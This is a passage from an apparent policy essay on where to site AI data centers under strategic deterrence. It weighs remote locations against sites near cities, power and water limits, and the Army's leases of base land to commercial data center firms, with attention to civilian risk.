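If the United States moved its main AI projects to the desert and China left its own beside large cities, each could still destroy the other's computers, but an American strike would kill many more civilians than a Chinese one. American leaders might therefore hesitate to strike when Chinese leaders would not. The threat of attack, which is supposed to restrain both sides, would then restrain the United States more than China.

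*Superintelligence Strategy* advises building at remote sites but doesn't propose that countries agree to do so, although it does suggest formal understandings against fortification. An agreement on location would be easier to check than most, since anyone with satellite pictures can measure the distance from a building to the nearest houses. Writing it would be harder, because China is much more crowded in the east than in the west, and the United States and China would have to agree on how far is far enough and which data centers count.

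The Safeguard missile defense program is a rough parallel. Nixon moved its sites away from major American cities when, by his count, the Soviet Union had 67 missile defense sites around Moscow. He didn't require the Soviets to do the same, and he argued that the move would make American intentions clearer before arms talks. The ABM Treaty followed in 1972. This shows that a state can act first without preventing later agreement, but the parallel is limited because Safeguard's sites were defensive and moving them out of the suburbs didn't make them noticeably easier to destroy.

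Moving data centers away from American cities would make the residents safer, whatever China does with its own data centers. The legal duty to separate military work from civilians also applies even if an enemy ignores it. If only one side moves, the imbalance therefore matters most to a government that was counting on its civilians for protection, which the law forbids.

### Which work could move

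AI training could move out of cities more easily than services that need to be near their users, which makes the proposal more practical. The automated AI research that rivals are supposed to fear under MAIM has no customers to be near. The hospital records and payment systems that would make a strike harmful could stay in the city after the strategic work moved out.

But companies can use the same machines for training and for answering requests. Reserving a remote campus for training would leave chips idle between runs, unless the developer filled the gaps with research or requests that can wait a few seconds.

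Some of the project would stay in cities even if its data centers moved. Electricians, cooling technicians and guards have to work on site, but the researchers who design the model can work from an office in San Francisco. A rival that wanted to delay the project might then try to assassinate the researchers instead of attacking the data center, which is one of the attacks Delaney lists. Towns are also at risk if they share a power station with the data center.

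### Power, land and time

The main obstacle to the proposal is electricity, which the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) calls the biggest constraint on building data centers. The report estimates that 60 percent of the capacity planned for 2027 was at a standstill in May 2026. Restricting AI projects to remote places would exclude some of the sites where power is available soonest. But it would not always raise costs, because energy is often cheaper in rural areas, and companies are already going there for that reason.

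A large data center at a remote site needs ample power and water. The proposed campus in rural Utah, one of the largest planned, would have a nine-gigawatt power station with its own gas pipeline, according to the Modern War Institute. Land is easy to find in such places, but water may be harder. Some large data centers use up to five million gallons a day, nearly 12 times what the Army wanted for Sentinel on Bainbridge Island. Newer systems that cool the chips directly need less water, but operators would have to overhaul many existing buildings to install them.

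Building a data center far from cities is still far cheaper than building one underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data center would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and would raise a project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars. The owner would struggle to enlarge it afterward, and a rival could sabotage it during the years of construction.

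Spreading the work over several places costs more than moving it, because each place needs its own equipment. The American Security Project says that a fully fault-tolerant system duplicates everything, including the AI hardware, and that the most extreme threats call for standby sites hundreds of miles away. Duplicating a campus that costs tens of billions of dollars means spending tens of billions more on machines that may sit idle. A government could reasonably pay that to keep air traffic control or a military network running, but a company training a commercial model has little reason to.

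The natural time to move AI work away from cities is when developers build new data centers. Existing buildings and power lines can't move, but developers replace their AI chips every few years and can choose a new site each time. If a government adopted city avoidance now, only for new campuses, the most advanced work might leave the cities within one or two generations of hardware, while the older sites kept serving customers.

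### Commercial data centers on Army bases

The American government owns a great deal of empty land and has begun to offer some of it for data centers. In March 2026 the Army conditionally chose two companies to build them on its bases, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026). The investment firm Carlyle would use about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss, Texas. CyrusOne, a data center company owned by funds of the investment firms KKR and BlackRock, would use about 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground, a weapons test site in the Utah desert.

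The companies would pay for everything and run the sites under what the Army calls an enhanced use lease. Bloomberg's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026) reports that each project should bring in billions of dollars of investment and that the leases last 50 years. An Army spokesperson quoted in Truthout's *Wall Street Is Pairing Up With the Army to Build Data Centers* said the Army would take payment in kind instead of cash. The Washington Times (2026) reports that this payment will be a dedicated portion of each data center's computing power, for the Army's AI-driven weapons and decision-making systems.

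According to that newspaper's schedule, Fort Bliss will be running at least minimally by fiscal year 2027, which ends in September 2027, and Dugway will start two years later. Even with the land ready, Dugway, the more remote site, would take about three years from the choice of a company to the start of computing.

Bloomberg attributes the Army's plan to the armed forces' growing need for AI computing. DefenseScoop's *Army picks companies to build commercial data centers at Fort Bliss* adds that the plan follows an executive order from President Trump. Nothing in the announcements suggests that the Army wanted to protect civilians or gain protection from their presence.

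A base isn't necessarily remote, either. Dugway is, but Fort Bliss stretches from the desert to the edge of El Paso, a city of nearly 700,000 people. Perkins Coie's *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (2026) names the other two bases in the Army's offer as Fort Hood, which is beside Killeen, and Fort Bragg, which is beside Fayetteville. A square of 1,384 acres is only about a mile and a half on each side, so the neighbors' safety depends on where on the base the building goes. Soldiers' families and civilian employees also live and work on large bases.

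A base could be worse than a city for the data centers' other customers. The Army calls these data centers commercial and takes only a share of the computing, so the companies will presumably sell the rest. A bank that rents machines at Fort Bliss would know that an armed force was using the building, because the lease provides for it, whereas in an ordinary data center it could hope that none was. In a war, the building could become a lawful target through both its use and its location, and an attacker would have little reason to presume that it was civilian.

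The Army's plan could therefore reduce one form of commingling while creating another. A strike at Dugway would threaten far fewer neighbors than a strike in a suburb, but weapons software and civilian business would share a building for up to 50 years. The site would also fail Delaney's test, which requires distance from critical military infrastructure as well as from civilians. An attack on a data center inside an Army base is an attack on the base, so the government would find it harder to treat as a limited act of sabotage.

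The leases give the Army a chance to avoid this. According to Perkins Coie, the federal government may keep ownership of the land and the right to regulate and inspect activity there. The Army could use that power to require a separate building and power supply for its own share, at a distance from the commercial halls, and to exclude customers whose services people's lives depend on. It could also lease the whole site and have no civilian tenants, but then it would have to pay for the computing that other customers would have bought.
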